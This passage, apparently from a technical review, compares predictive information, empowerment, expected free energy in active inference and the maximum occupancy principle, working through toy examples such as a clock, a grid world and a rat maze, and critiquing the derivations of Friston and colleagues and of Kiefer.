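The agent whose two actions, left and right, each fail 10% of the time satisfies it too. Its predictive information depends on how it chooses between them:

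| Rule for choosing | Predictive information | Information from action to result | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Toss a coin | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Repeat the last result | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Repeat it nine times in ten, otherwise do the opposite | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Predictive information equals the information from action to result whenever the agent's rule is deterministic. If the rule also leads to the mixture of actions that maximizes this information, predictive information reaches its upper bound, empowerment.

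The bound applies only to one-step predictive information. The robot that repeats a random sequence of ten moves has 10 bits of full predictive information, but its one-step empowerment is 1 bit if left and right are its only moves and both are reliable. An agent without memory cannot exceed the bound in this way, because its observations under the same condition form a first-order Markov process, so its full and one-step predictive information are equal. According to *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, existing implementations of predictive information use agents without memory.

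### A clock that the agent only watches

Suppose an agent can see the hand of the earlier clock with 16 positions but can't move it. Over time every position comes up equally often, and each reading determines the next, so predictive information is 4 bits. Empowerment is zero, because the next reading is the same whatever the agent does. The bound fails because the clock itself links each reading to the next, independently of the agent's action.

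If the agent is now given a button that makes the hand skip one position, its empowerment is 1 bit in every state, since it can choose between two results. If it never presses the button, predictive information remains 4 bits. If it presses the button at random half the time, each reading has two equally likely successors, and predictive information falls to 3 bits, a loss equal to this agent's empowerment.

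Momentum of this kind is common in real machines. The single robot with one controller per wheel had it, so its wheels could not reach a requested speed at once. When the speed reading was in the fastest reverse bin, three of the four possible commands led to the same next reading, the slower reverse bin. The robot therefore had at most two distinguishable choices from that state, and its one-step empowerment there was at most 1 bit per wheel. Its predictive information was still 1.80 bits per wheel, mainly because it alternated between the two reverse speeds, or the two forward ones, and changed direction about once in twenty opportunities.

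#### Do other versions avoid the problem?

Time-local predictive information is zero for the clock, because the reading at the start of the window determines the rest. *A measure of statistical complexity based on predictive information* (2010) describes another variant, the predictive information rate, which is the average information that one observation provides about the future when the whole past is known. It is also zero for the clock. For a first-order Markov stream, the rate equals the time-local version with a two-step window, averaged over the starting readings.

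Neither variant measures control. If the hand moves one position forwards or backwards at random, both give 0.5 bits, even though the agent has no influence on the hand. In Martius and colleagues' version, a world that amplifies its own disturbances scores highly even if the robot's motors do nothing.

*The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011) defines predictive information differently, as the mutual information between the motor command and the next sensor reading. Empowerment is the maximum of a similar quantity, but predictive information defined this way can exceed it. Suppose the agent watching the clock turns an unconnected dial to match the hand. The dial setting then predicts the next reading perfectly and shares 4 bits with it, while empowerment is still zero. Empowerment fixes the starting state and lets the sender choose the input freely, so it does not count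 a correlation between the action and the state as influence.

### Realised and potential information

For an agent that observes its full state, the information that the present state and action together give about the next state splits exactly into two parts:

$$I(S_t,A_t;S_{t+1})=I(S_t;S_{t+1})+I(A_t;S_{t+1}\mid S_t)$$

The first part is one-step predictive information. The second is the information the action adds for an observer who already knows the state, and it can't exceed the average one-step empowerment of the states the agent visits. With the clock and the random button, the parts are 3 bits and 1 bit. For the two unreliable actions, tossing a coin gives 0 and 0.53 bits, and repeating the last result gives 0.53 and 0 bits.

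The second part is always zero for an agent with a deterministic rule, because an observer who knows the state can work out the action. The agent's empowerment may still be high, since empowerment depends on what the agent could do, whatever its policy. Predictive information depends on what the current policy produces, averaged over the states it visits. The two measures have a similar form, but the bound applies only where the world's state does not carry over by itself from one step to the next.

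The same difference determines what each quantity rewards once a pole is upright. Zahedi, Martius and Ay chose the cart-pole task partly because balancing the pole contradicts their objective. A pole held still gives a constant angle reading and therefore no predictive information, so an agent that seeks predictive information in the pole's angle has a reason to keep the pole moving. Empowerment is high when the pole is upright, as with the upright pendulum, even if the agent never moves it, so an empowerment-seeking agent succeeds by keeping it upright.

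## The claim that empowerment is a special case of expected free energy

Predictive information and empowerment both ignore an agent's preferences. Active inference scores a plan partly by whether it leads to outcomes the agent prefers and partly by what the agent would learn from it. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) claim, in an appendix to *Sophisticated Inference*, that empowerment is the special case in which all plans satisfy the agent's preferences equally well. With the score active inference normally uses, this is true if each plan has a different observable result. It generally fails when several plans have the same result, and Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment through a channel because of such cases.

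### Variational free energy

An active inference agent has a generative model, its own probability model of how states, observations and actions hang together. It cannot see the hidden state s directly. After an observation o it forms a belief Q(s), and the variational free energy measures how good that belief is:

$$F=\sum_s Q(s)\log_2\frac{Q(s)}{P(o,s)}=-\log_2P(o)+D[\,Q(s)\,\|\,P(s\mid o)\,]$$

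D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂(Q/P) under Q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The term −log₂ P(o) is the surprisal, which is large if the agent's model gave the observation a low probability. Since D is never negative, F is an upper bound on the surprisal, and the two are equal when the agent's belief is the exact Bayesian posterior.

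Suppose someone indoors thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, then hears drumming on the roof. Their model gives drumming a probability of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in dry weather, so the overall probability of drumming is 0.5 and its surprisal is 1 bit. If they don't update their belief, F is 1.74 bits. If they raise the probability of rain to 90%, F falls to 1 bit.

### Expected free energy in two forms

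Planning concerns observations the agent hasn't made yet. In this literature a policy, written π, is usually a fixed sequence of actions. It therefore corresponds to the message in empowerment's channel, and not to a rule for choosing actions. For each policy the model predicts a final state, Q(s | π), and a final observation, Q(o | π). Preferences take the form of another probability distribution, P\*(o), which gives high probability to the outcomes the agent likes. The expected free energy of a policy is then

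$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{D[\,Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,P^*(o)\,]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{H(O\mid S,\pi)}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Rearranging the same quantity gives

$$G(\pi)=-\underbrace{\mathbb E_{Q(o\mid\pi)}[\log_2P^*(o)]}_{\text{expected utility}}-\underbrace{I(S;O\mid\pi)}_{\text{information gain}}$$

The information gain is how much the agent expects the observation to tell it about the hidden state, given that it follows the policy.

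Friston and colleagues use a maze in which a rat doesn't know whether the reward is on the left or the right. A cue in another arm indicates the correct side 95% of the time. In a simplified version, the rat can either look at the cue, where it will see "left" or "right", or stay where it is and see its starting place. It likes all three observations equally.

| | Look at the cue | Stay |
|---|---|---|
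| Risk | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| Ambiguity | 0.29 | 0 |
| Expected utility | −1.58 | −1.58 |
| Information gain | 0.71 | 0 |
| G | 0.87 | 1.58 |

Both forms give the same G, and looking has the lower G by exactly the information gain. Agents usually choose each policy with probability proportional to 2^(−G), so this rat would look about 62% of the time.

Friston and colleagues mostly define preferences over hidden states instead of observations. The risk is then D[Q(s | π) ‖ P\*(s)], which is at least as large as the risk over observations. The difference is the average divergence between what the agent would believe about the state after an observation and what its preference model implies about the state given that observation. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) likewise moves from one risk to the other by assuming this difference is small.

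### The claim in the appendix

Friston and colleagues obtain several known methods by removing terms from G. Removing the preferences leaves information gain, the criterion in Bayesian experimental design. Removing the ambiguity term gives KL control, which steers a system's distribution over states towards a target distribution. Removing information gain leaves expected utility.

Empowerment takes more than removing a term. Friston and colleagues average G over the policies the agent might choose and subtract the policy entropy H(Π), which is large if the agent spreads its choices over many policies. They call this combination generalised free energy. They also give the ambiguity a weight, β:

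$$F_\beta=\text{average risk}+\beta\,H(O\mid S)-H(\Pi),\qquad \beta=\frac{H(\Pi\mid S)}{H(O\mid S)}$$

Here H(Π | S) is the uncertainty about which policy the agent followed, for someone who knows the final state. With this choice of β the weighted ambiguity equals H(Π | S), and since H(Π) − H(Π | S) is a mutual information,

$$F_\beta=\text{average risk}-I(\Pi;S)$$

Friston and colleagues call I(Π; S) empowerment. They conclude that minimising free energy maximises it, and that empowerment is therefore a special case of active inference "when all policies are equally risky". (In the preprint, the next formula, which splits I(Π; S) into policy entropy and ambiguity, seems to have a sign reversed, though the text around it describes the split correctly.)

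Their definition of empowerment uses the channel from policies to the final hidden state, whereas the usual definition uses the channel from policies to the agent's observation. On the grid with a pushable box that the agent cannot see, the usual five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. The version in the appendix would also count the unseen positions of the box and give up to 7.79 bits.

The weight β also depends on how often the agent chooses each policy, so it isn't a fixed setting of the agent. If the agent sees its state perfectly, H(O | S) is zero, so β has no finite value, or is 0/0 if the final state also identifies the policy. Ordinary active inference uses β = 1, which matches I(Π; S) only if H(Π | S) and H(O | S) happen to be equal.

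### Without preferences

Kiefer first considers the simpler case of an agent without preferences. G is then the negative of the information gain, so minimising G maximises the mutual information between hidden states and observations. He argues that such an agent therefore chooses states that maximise the mutual information between actions and observations, as empowerment requires.

The last step doesn't follow. A policy affects the observation only through the state, so the information between state and observation splits exactly into two parts:

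$$I(S;O)=I(\Pi;O)+I(S;O\mid\Pi)$$

Empowerment maximises I(Π; O), whereas G contains the average information gain, I(S; O | Π). The two terms add up to I(S, Π; O), and an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other.

In the middle of the walled grid, for instance, the agent knows where each of its five actions will take it, so the information gain is zero for all of them, while one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits. The rat, by contrast, can gain information by reading the cue, which gives it a reason to do so under G. Empowerment gives it no such reason, because the rat can move to any of four places that look different, and its one-step empowerment is 2 bits whether or not it has read the cue.

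*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) finds that G and information gain are equivalent only when the posterior is exact and the policy fully determines the observations. Its formulation of G keeps an entropy term, so G favours observations that are both informative and predictable. The equivalence is nearly trivial, because an observation that the agent can predict with certainty provides no information gain to maximise.

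### Risk contains the information between policy and outcome

The claim treats risk as a separate term that one can set aside. But averaging the risk over the agent's policies gives

$$\text{average risk}=I(\Pi;O)+D[\,Q(O)\,\|\,P^*(O)\,]$$

where Q(O) is the agent's average outcome distribution, mixed over all the policies it might choose. This is an identity for any preferences. The more the outcome depends on the policy, the higher the average risk. An agent that minimises risk therefore has a reason to reduce the very quantity that empowerment maximises.

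This is clearest if the agent prefers its own average outcomes, because the divergence on the right is then zero and the average risk equals I(Π; O). If an agent in the middle of the grid chooses its five actions equally often, each action leads to a cell that the agent reaches a fifth of the time. Each action therefore has a risk of 2.32 bits, which equals the agent's empowerment. If the agent always stays put and prefers what it then sees, the risk is zero.

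Kiefer regards something close to these preferences as the more principled choice, though they may sound contrived. He cites a formulation by Da Costa and colleagues in which the preference model is the agent's ordinary generative model averaged over actions. Friston and colleagues also reach this result in their appendix. They prove that generalised free energy is an upper bound on the risk of the average outcome, and they note that policies and outcomes become independent when the agent minimises the bound, which makes I(Π; O) zero.

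The formula behind the special-case claim has the same problem. It subtracts I(Π; S) from the average risk over states, but that risk already contains I(Π; S) with a plus sign. The two cancel:

$$F_\beta=D[\,Q(S)\,\|\,P^*(S)\,]$$

The only remaining term measures how far the agent's average distribution over final states is from the one it prefers. If the agent wants to be in one particular cell, it minimises this term by always going there, and I(Π; S) is then zero. Friston and colleagues focus mostly on what they call steady state, where the average distribution matches the preferred one. F_β is zero at steady state, however much the agent's choices affect where it ends up. A diagram in the paper shows risk at steady state as the mutual information between policies and hidden states.

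### When all policies are equally risky

This difficulty disappears if every policy has the same risk r, because the agent then cannot change the average risk by changing how often it uses each policy. In that case F_β = r − I(Π; S), and the lowest value of F_β over all mixtures of policies is r minus the channel capacity from policies to final states. So with equal risk and β free to vary in this way, the claim in the appendix is correct for empowerment over states.

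All policies have the same risk if nothing is random and the agent likes all states equally, because each policy then leads to a single, equally preferred state. Risks can also be equal if the agent's preferences match the mixture of outcomes that achieves the channel capacity. A standard theorem about channels then guarantees that every policy in use has a risk equal to the capacity. For the two actions that each fail 10% of the time, with both results equally preferred, the risk of each action and the empowerment are both 0.53 bits, so the free energy r − I is zero. If an agent's preferences matched its best mixture wherever it started, its free energy would be zero everywhere and could not be used to tell which starting states have more empowerment.

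Active inference normally uses β = 1, so what remains after the equal risk is ambiguity minus policy entropy. The agent's best mixture of policies then has a free energy of

$$\min\;\bigl(\text{average }G-H(\Pi)\bigr)=-\log_2\sum_\pi2^{-G(\pi)}$$

If all the policies have the same G, this equals G minus the logarithm of the number of policies, whether or not those policies lead to different outcomes.

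If an agent on a 4 × 4 grid sees its position and prefers all 16 cells equally, every action has a risk of 4 bits and no ambiguity. In the middle of the grid, its five actions lead to five different cells. In a corner, three of them leave it where it is, and in a cell with walls on all sides, all five do.

| Agent's position | Different results | Lowest average G − H(Π) | Lowest risk − I(Π; S) | Empowerment |
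|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 5 | 1.68 bits | 1.68 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.68 bits | 2.42 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Walled-in cell | 1 | 1.68 bits | 4.00 bits | 0 bits |

The standard free energy is the same in all three places, so an agent that used it to compare them would have no preference between the walled-in cell and the middle. The version with I(Π; S) ranks them correctly, but only because the mutual information was added to it explicitly. Adjusting β can't produce this term, because the ambiguity that β multiplies is zero here.

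Friston and colleagues explain empowerment as avoiding situations with only one "escape route". Maximizing policy entropy does not ensure this, because choosing evenly among five actions that all lead into a wall has the same policy entropy as choosing evenly among five exits.

The problem arises even on an endless open grid, without corners or sealed cells, when the horizon is longer than one step. Two steps allow 25 action sequences but only 13 final cells, so the maximum policy entropy is 4.64 bits, while empowerment is 3.70 bits.

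Empowerment and G differ over more than duplicates, because random movement and a faulty sensor have different effects on G. Suppose again that an agent can go left or right and sees the wrong result 10% of the time. Empowerment is 0.53 bits whether the movement or the sensor causes the error, since the channel from action to observation is the same.

- If the sensor is at fault, ambiguity is 0.47 bits and policy entropy can reach 1 bit. The difference is 0.53 bits, which matches.
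- If the movement is at fault and the sensor is perfect, ambiguity is zero. What remains is 1 bit, nearly twice the empowerment.

If risk is equal across policies, the standard free energy gives the information from policy to observation exactly when H(O | S) = H(Π | O). That is, someone who knows the state must be as uncertain about the observation as someone who knows the observation is about the policy. If every policy has a distinct visible effect and nothing is random, both entropies are zero and empowerment is a true special case. With random sensors, the equality can also hold, as it does above, but only for particular probabilities.

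In the appendix, Friston and colleagues distinguish simple systems, where the final state reveals the policy that led to it, from general ones such as "mice and men", where many policies lead to the same state. Policy entropy equals I(Π; S) only in the simple systems, which suggests that the equality is rare. In the general systems, which the theory is mainly about, policy entropy overstates how much the agent's choices affect the final state.

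### Kiefer's free energy of empowerment

Kiefer also works in the opposite direction, starting from empowerment and trying to arrive at free energy. He writes the mutual information between policy and outcome as

$$I(\Pi;O)=H(\Pi)-H(O\mid\Pi)$$

He then reverses the sign, which gives an expression with the form of a free energy, an energy minus an entropy. The energy is the unpredictability of outcomes, and the entropy is that of the policy. He rewrites the expression as ambiguity minus I(Π; S), and concludes that empowerment alone yields both a drive to reduce ambiguity and a drive towards control.

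Kiefer starts from an incorrect equation. Mutual information equals both H(Π) − H(Π | O) and H(O) − H(O | Π). He gives both forms for general variables earlier in the paper, but here he combines the first term of one with the second term of the other. The result is correct only if policies and outcomes have the same entropy. The error appears in both the February 2025 preprint and the peer-reviewed version published in *Entropy* on 31 March.

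Suppose an agent presses one of two unconnected buttons, each half the time, while a display shows one of 16 numbers at random. The mutual information between button and display is zero, but Kiefer's expression gives 1 − 4 = −3 bits, and mutual information cannot be negative. In the walled-in cell, the expression gives 2.32 bits when the agent uses its five useless actions equally often. This is the same confusion of policy entropy with control, but here it is in the definition of empowerment itself.

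The rewriting has a gap too. It treats the unpredictability of the outcome as ambiguity plus uncertainty about the state, and omits whatever uncertainty about the state is left after the observation. The correct relation between the two kinds of empowerment is

$$I(\Pi;O)=I(\Pi;S)-I(\Pi;S\mid O)$$

The amount to subtract is the information about the policy that is in the state but does not reach the sensor. Ambiguity is a poor substitute for it. For example, an agent in the middle of the grid whose sensor is stuck on one reading has zero ambiguity, because its observations are perfectly predictable. Ambiguity minus I(Π; S) is then −2.32 bits at best, the same as for an agent that sees everything, even though the agent with the stuck sensor has zero empowerment.

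Kiefer's derivation therefore adds no independent support for the claim. It gives correct values in the case that already worked, where every policy has its own visible effect. His wider thesis, that empowerment and active inference both maximise entropy under constraints, doesn't depend on this equation. Kiefer also accepts that preferences change behaviour considerably, and adds in the journal version that an agent committed to a goal stops keeping its options open.

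### Where expected free energy comes from

Friston and colleagues claim that active inference is derived from first principles and that most or even all other accounts of optimal behaviour are special cases of it. If G had no such derivation, showing that empowerment is a special case of it would do little to explain why an organism should minimise G or maximise empowerment.

In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) examine the common argument that an agent that minimises variational free energy now must also minimise the free energy it expects in the future. They extend variational free energy to future observations in what they consider the natural way, call the result the free energy of the future, and find that minimising it discourages exploration.

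The reason is that variational free energy includes a penalty for complexity, the divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation. For one observation, this penalty stops the agent from reading too much into the data. Averaged over future observations, the same divergence is the information gain, but it still counts as a penalty. If preferences play no part, looking at the cue gives the rat a penalty of 1 bit, with 0.29 bits for the cue's unreliability and 0.71 for the change in the rat's beliefs. Staying has no penalty, so the rat would stay.

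G equals this quantity minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues therefore conclude that the exploration term in G doesn't follow from minimising free energy into the future. They propose replacing G with the free energy of the expected future, which measures the divergence between the agent's predicted and desired futures. This keeps a term for exploration and has a clearer rationale. The replacement doesn't help the special-case claim, though, because the average of this divergence over policies, like average risk, contains the information between policy and future with a plus sign.

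Defenders of the theory accept part of this. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), expected free energy is an action in the physicist's sense, a quantity that belongs to a whole path and is smallest for the most likely one. It is not a bound, whereas variational free energy is a bound on surprisal. The form of G then depends on assuming that the random fluctuations affecting the agent's own states are small. So the two sides agree that G is not simply an average of future variational free energy, but disagree about whether it has another adequate derivation.

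Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) put the problem more formally in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. The literature has four formulas for G: risk over states plus ambiguity, risk over observations plus ambiguity, information gain with expected utility, and an expected energy with an entropy. The paper's 2024 preprint defines the "unification problem" as finding one root definition, a distribution for what the agent forecasts and another for what it targets, from which all four formulas follow.

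Champion and colleagues analyse two candidates for the root.

| Root definition | Justification | Formulas recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations plus ambiguity | No rigorous one so far | All four, if the target distribution has the same sensor model as the agent |
| Risk over states plus ambiguity | One exists | Risk over states plus ambiguity; energy and entropy |

The condition on the sensor model restricts an agent's preferences over observations. Suppose the sensor reports left or right and is wrong 10% of the time. Even an agent that is always on the left will see "left" only 90% of the time. No preference over states corresponds to wanting to see "left" 99% of the time, so the condition rules that preference out. If the sensor loses no information, the agent can have any preferences over observations.

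The two candidate definitions support different parts of the empowerment claim. The appendix to *Sophisticated Inference* uses risk over states, the definition that has a justification, and arrives at the information between policies and hidden states. Empowerment usually concerns observations, and the matching definition has no rigorous justification yet. Kiefer's first argument, that G without preferences is information gain, also needs a formula that does not follow from the state-based definition.

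This dispute does not affect the algebra of the special case. If each policy has its own visible outcome and all outcomes are equally preferred, generalised free energy is a constant minus the information between policies and outcomes, however G is derived. The dispute does matter for the further suggestion that an organism's interest in empowerment follows from the principles behind active inference. Champion and colleagues say that the literature does propose a unification based on the free energy principle, but specifically for systems without random fluctuations.

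## The view that all of these maximise entropy under constraints

Kiefer argues more broadly that empowerment, active inference and the maximum occupancy principle all maximise entropy and differ only in the constraints. The maximum occupancy principle is a natural starting point because its formula contains only entropy terms.

### The maximum occupancy principle

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) proposes that animals act to occupy as much as possible of the space of future paths through actions and states. In this account, food and survival matter only as means to that goal. An animal moves for the sake of moving, and it eats because a starved animal can't move. Most theories of behaviour instead assume that animals seek rewards and explore in order to find more of them.

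In their model, π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, so π is a rule for reacting to states and not a fixed sequence of actions. The probability that the world then moves to state s′ is p(s′ | s, a). A path earns the return

$$R=-\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\log_2\left[\pi(a_t\mid s_t)^{\alpha}\;p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)^{\beta}\right]$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less. Improbable actions and improbable outcomes earn more than probable ones. The value of a state is the average return from there:

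$$V(s)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\alpha H(A\mid s_t)+\beta H(S_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right]$$

The first entropy is the unpredictability of the agent's choice, with weight α, and the second is the unpredictability of the world's response, with weight β. Only the ratio of the weights affects behaviour. Most of the experiments use α = 1 and β = 0, so the agent maximises only action entropy.

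Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy in which the gain from a step depends only on the step's probability, falls smoothly as that probability rises, and adds up over successive steps. The theorem does not show that animals seek occupancy. It concerns the joint probability of an action and its outcome, which gives the entropy of actions and the entropy of outcomes given actions the same weight. Setting β = 0 is therefore a further choice, although it makes no difference in a world without randomness, where the second entropy is zero.

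### Death as a state without choices

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues model death as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where its only available action is "stay". The entropies of its actions and states are zero there, so the state has a value of zero. With discrete actions and states, entropy is never negative, so no state can be worse than death, and the agent tends to avoid it. The researchers call this tendency an implicit "survival instinct". It can produce behaviour that looks goal-directed. For example, a simulated mouse with plenty of energy ran from a cat, while a starving one risked capture to reach food.

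The agent's tendency to stay alive is stronger when its future actions can be more varied. Suppose an agent on a ledge can either wait or jump to its death, with β = 0 and γ = 0.99. Its best policy is to jump with a probability of about 3.3% at each step, because the option of jumping is its only source of variety. If it has four harmless actions instead of one, each future step is worth about 2 bits, so staying alive is worth about 200 bits and the probability of jumping falls to about 2⁻²⁰⁰.

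The agent's tendency to stay alive also depends on how the modeller lists the available actions. In the original formula, being alive scores higher than being dead because a living agent has more actions available. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider replacing action entropy with relative entropy, which compares the agent's choices with a uniform choice among the available actions. The best possible score is then zero in every state, dead or alive, and the agent acts at random even if this kills it.

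In their grid worlds, an agent has nine actions in open space and fewer next to a wall. If all nine were available everywhere, moves into walls would count as choices, and with β = 0 a sealed cell would have the same value as an open room. The policy entropy in active inference has the same defect, because it also counts actions that have no effect.

Continuous actions raise a different difficulty, because their entropy can be negative. A torque drawn uniformly from an interval of width ½ has an entropy of −1 bit, and changing the unit of torque changes this number. Zero is then no longer the lowest possible value, and whether staying alive has a higher value than dying can depend on the units. This need not cause trouble in practice, since Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' simulated four-legged robot has continuous actions and learned to stay on its feet.

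### Three constraints

Kiefer's idea of constrained entropy comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who proposed that one should assume the most spread-out probability distribution that fits what one knows. What one knows is the constraint. Kiefer applies this form to the three proposals:

| Proposal | Entropy to maximise | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Action sequences, or the observations they lead to | Controllability: actions and observations must predict each other |
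| Active inference | Predicted states and, in generalised free energy, policies | Model evidence: observations must be probable under the agent's model |
| Maximum occupancy | Actions and the states that follow them | The division of the world into actions and states |

The first two constraints are terms in the formulas. Empowerment subtracts the uncertainty about actions that remains once the observation is known, and active inference adds a cost for improbable observations. The third constraint is not in the occupancy formula. Kiefer argues that the model supplies it, because there must already be an agent with a set of actions before anyone can calculate the entropy of its choices.

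The word "constraint" thus covers a penalty for uncontrolled outcomes, a penalty for unwanted outcomes, and an assumption about what the agent is. Kiefer's argument for unity is weakest for occupancy, because empowerment and active inference also assume a division between the agent's actions and everything else.

### A negative weight on state entropy

The occupancy formula approximates empowerment when β is negative, because the agent then prefers varied actions with predictable results. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention this case and note that, unlike empowerment, the resulting quantity would add up over steps. Kiefer accepts the approximation but thinks it departs from the spirit of the occupancy principle, which is defined with β at zero or more.

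With α = 1 and β = −1, the reward for one step is

$$H(A\mid s)-H(S'\mid s,A)$$

This is the expression that Kiefer mistook for mutual information, with actions and next states in place of policies and outcomes. For agents that choose evenly among their actions, the values for one step are:

| Situation | Occupancy reward, β = −1 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions that each fail 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
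| Corner of the walled grid, five actions | 2.32 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Walled-in cell, five actions | 2.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Two unconnected buttons, random display of 16 numbers | −3 bits | 0 bits |

The approximation is good when each action typically has a different result. It overestimates control when several actions have the same result and underestimates it when the world is noisy.

The negative value in the last row matters because death has a value of zero. If every future step contributes −3 bits, an agent with γ = 0.99 values life at −300 bits and prefers to die. Empowerment cannot fall below zero, so an empowerment-seeking agent would only be indifferent between living and dying.

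### Would death really have low entropy?

Kiefer's main objection to occupancy is that a state of zero entropy is a poor model of death. When a real organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down, and its matter drifts towards thermal equilibrium, the state of maximum entropy. An agent that only maximised entropy should therefore favour death. Kiefer concludes that occupancy agents avoid death only because their designers have given them a distinction between self and world, a kind of "sense of self".

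The preprint of February 2025 calls death a state of much higher entropy. The published paper is more cautious, adding that death may involve less entropy caused by the agent. This is a substantial concession, because with β = 0 occupancy counts only the entropy of the agent's own actions, and a corpse takes no actions, however disordered its molecules become.

The objection has more force when β is above zero. If a living agent chooses evenly among five actions with predictable results, it scores 2.32 bits per step. If its remains would jump at random among 1,000 configurations, death scores 9.97 bits per step multiplied by β, which is higher than the living agent's score once β exceeds about 0.23.

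This example requires a model that tracks the corpse and treats its changes as random. Occupancy measures only how uncertain the next state is when the present one is known, so high thermodynamic entropy isn't enough. Even for a gas at equilibrium, this uncertainty is zero if the model follows every molecule by deterministic mechanics, or if it records only the temperature and pressure, which no longer change. Kiefer moves from thermodynamic entropy to this uncertainty without showing that a corpse would score highly on it.

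The part of the objection that still holds concerns modelling. The occupancy formula doesn't determine which variables belong to the agent, which actions it has, or what happens to its list of actions when it dies. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues partly agree, since they describe internal states such as energy, together with absorbing states, as critical for interesting behaviour.

### The occupancy side's response

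The occupancy researchers do not appear to have directly answered the argument about physical death. The closest thing to a reply is *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, by Manolis Mylonas and Rubén Moreno-Bote, who is one of the principle's originators. They cite Kiefer's view that the constraint keeping the agent alive is explicit in active inference and implicit in occupancy. They grant that the implicit constraint works through terminal states, where the agent has only one action left. Their simulations use β = 0, so the entropy of a decaying body could not affect the results.

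The paper also shows that writing the constraint down explicitly creates a problem, because an active inference agent that plans into the indefinite future needs a number for the free energy of being dead. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote give the state of zero energy a preference of 10⁻⁶. Being dead then adds −ln 10⁻⁶ ≈ 13.8 nats of free energy per step (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 the total is about 1,382 nats.

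With this value, their agent lived long but became nearly deterministic and used only a small part of the grid. With a cost of zero, agents that chose fairly randomly preferred near-starvation to a full energy store, probably because life in this world always carries some ambiguity, which adds to free energy at every step until death. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote chose 100 because the agent then both survived and explored. That cost corresponds to a preference of 0.37 for death, whereas they use 10⁻⁶ elsewhere in the same formula.

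Occupancy avoids this tuning because its rewards are never negative when actions are discrete. But it does so by treating death as a state without choices, so the modeller still sets the value of death.

### Where occupancy and active inference coincide

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe the free energy principle as almost the opposite of theirs, because it makes an agent seek a set of preferred states. They also prove that minimising expected free energy leads to a deterministic policy. Kiefer replies that a full treatment would also maximise the entropy of the policy, as generalised free energy does. He concludes that the main remaining difference is whether there is an explicit model-evidence constraint.

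For one class of worlds this is exactly right. Suppose the agent sees its full state, so that there is no ambiguity, and replans at every step. Its average risk over next states, minus its policy entropy, is

$$-H(A\mid s)-H(S'\mid s,A)-\mathbb E\,[\log_2P^*(S')]$$

If the agent prefers all N states equally, the last term is the constant log₂ N, and the remaining terms are the occupancy reward with α = β = 1 and the sign reversed. Minimising this free energy over time, with the same discount, is therefore equivalent to maximising occupancy. Occupancy with equal weights is thus a special case of this form of active inference, and the occupancy theorem singles out equal weights.

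The special case requires equal preferences for all states, including death. An active inference agent with no preference for life would still avoid death if dying left it with only one action. Kiefer's contrast between an explicit and an implicit constraint is therefore slightly misleading. Once active inference includes policy entropy, it has the implicit constraint too, and a preference for life is an additional, explicit constraint.

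The simulations by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote don't test this equivalence. Their active inference agent chooses actions with some randomness, but its estimate of future free energy does not subtract the policy entropy. The estimate therefore doesn't reward variety in the agent's future actions, which the occupancy agent maximises.

### What the common form predicts

The claim that an agent maximises entropy under constraints has little content until the constraints are specified, because any pattern of behaviour, however regular, maximises entropy under some constraints. For example, an agent that goes left nine times in ten maximises entropy under the constraint that it goes left that often. More generally, any policy π has the most entropy of all distributions for which the average of −log₂ π(a) equals its value under π.

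Kiefer also suggests that the proposals converge on the longest timescale. If an agent's model can change, including the boundary between agent and world, then everything eventually gathers evidence for a universe at equilibrium, where no agents remain. Even if this is true, it applies equally to rocks, so it can't explain what agents do before then.

If one fixed the constraints beforehand, a common form could still predict that behaviour will be as variable as the constraints permit, even after the agent has learned everything about its surroundings. Occupancy and active inference with policy entropy both predict this. Empowerment does not, because it maximises the entropy of a hypothetical mixture of actions that the agent may never take. An agent that moves towards states of high empowerment can therefore behave in a completely predictable way.

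Kiefer doesn't derive such a prediction, and he describes the central insight as hardly new. He says he aims to show how accounts that others had already compared fit one general perspective. Tiomkin and colleagues propose a unification that covers fewer theories but includes an algorithm for calculating the quantities it relates.

There is some evidence that behaviour stays variable after learning. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that mice still sometimes choose at random in simple two-way tasks after long training. Adult male songbirds vary their songs more when they sing alone than during courtship. The birds are the more interesting case because their variability falls when a mistake might lose them a mate, but the same would happen if their nervous systems were simply noisy and suppressing the noise took effort. The observations count against models in which learning removes all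 randomness, but they don't show whether animals seek randomness.

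## The view that they are separate objectives for the same kind of agent

Kiefer looks for one principle behind several objectives. Biehl and colleagues leave the objectives as they are and ask how much of the agent can stay the same when its objective changes. Salge and Polani, two of those colleagues, helped develop empowerment. Friston was one of the two reviewers of the group's August 2018 paper.

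### Four parts of active inference

Accounts of active inference usually present perception and action as one process, in which minimising free energy both updates the agent's beliefs and selects its actions. Biehl and colleagues take apart a version that Friston and several co-authors published in 2015, and find four components:

- Inference updates the agent's beliefs in the light of what it has done and observed.
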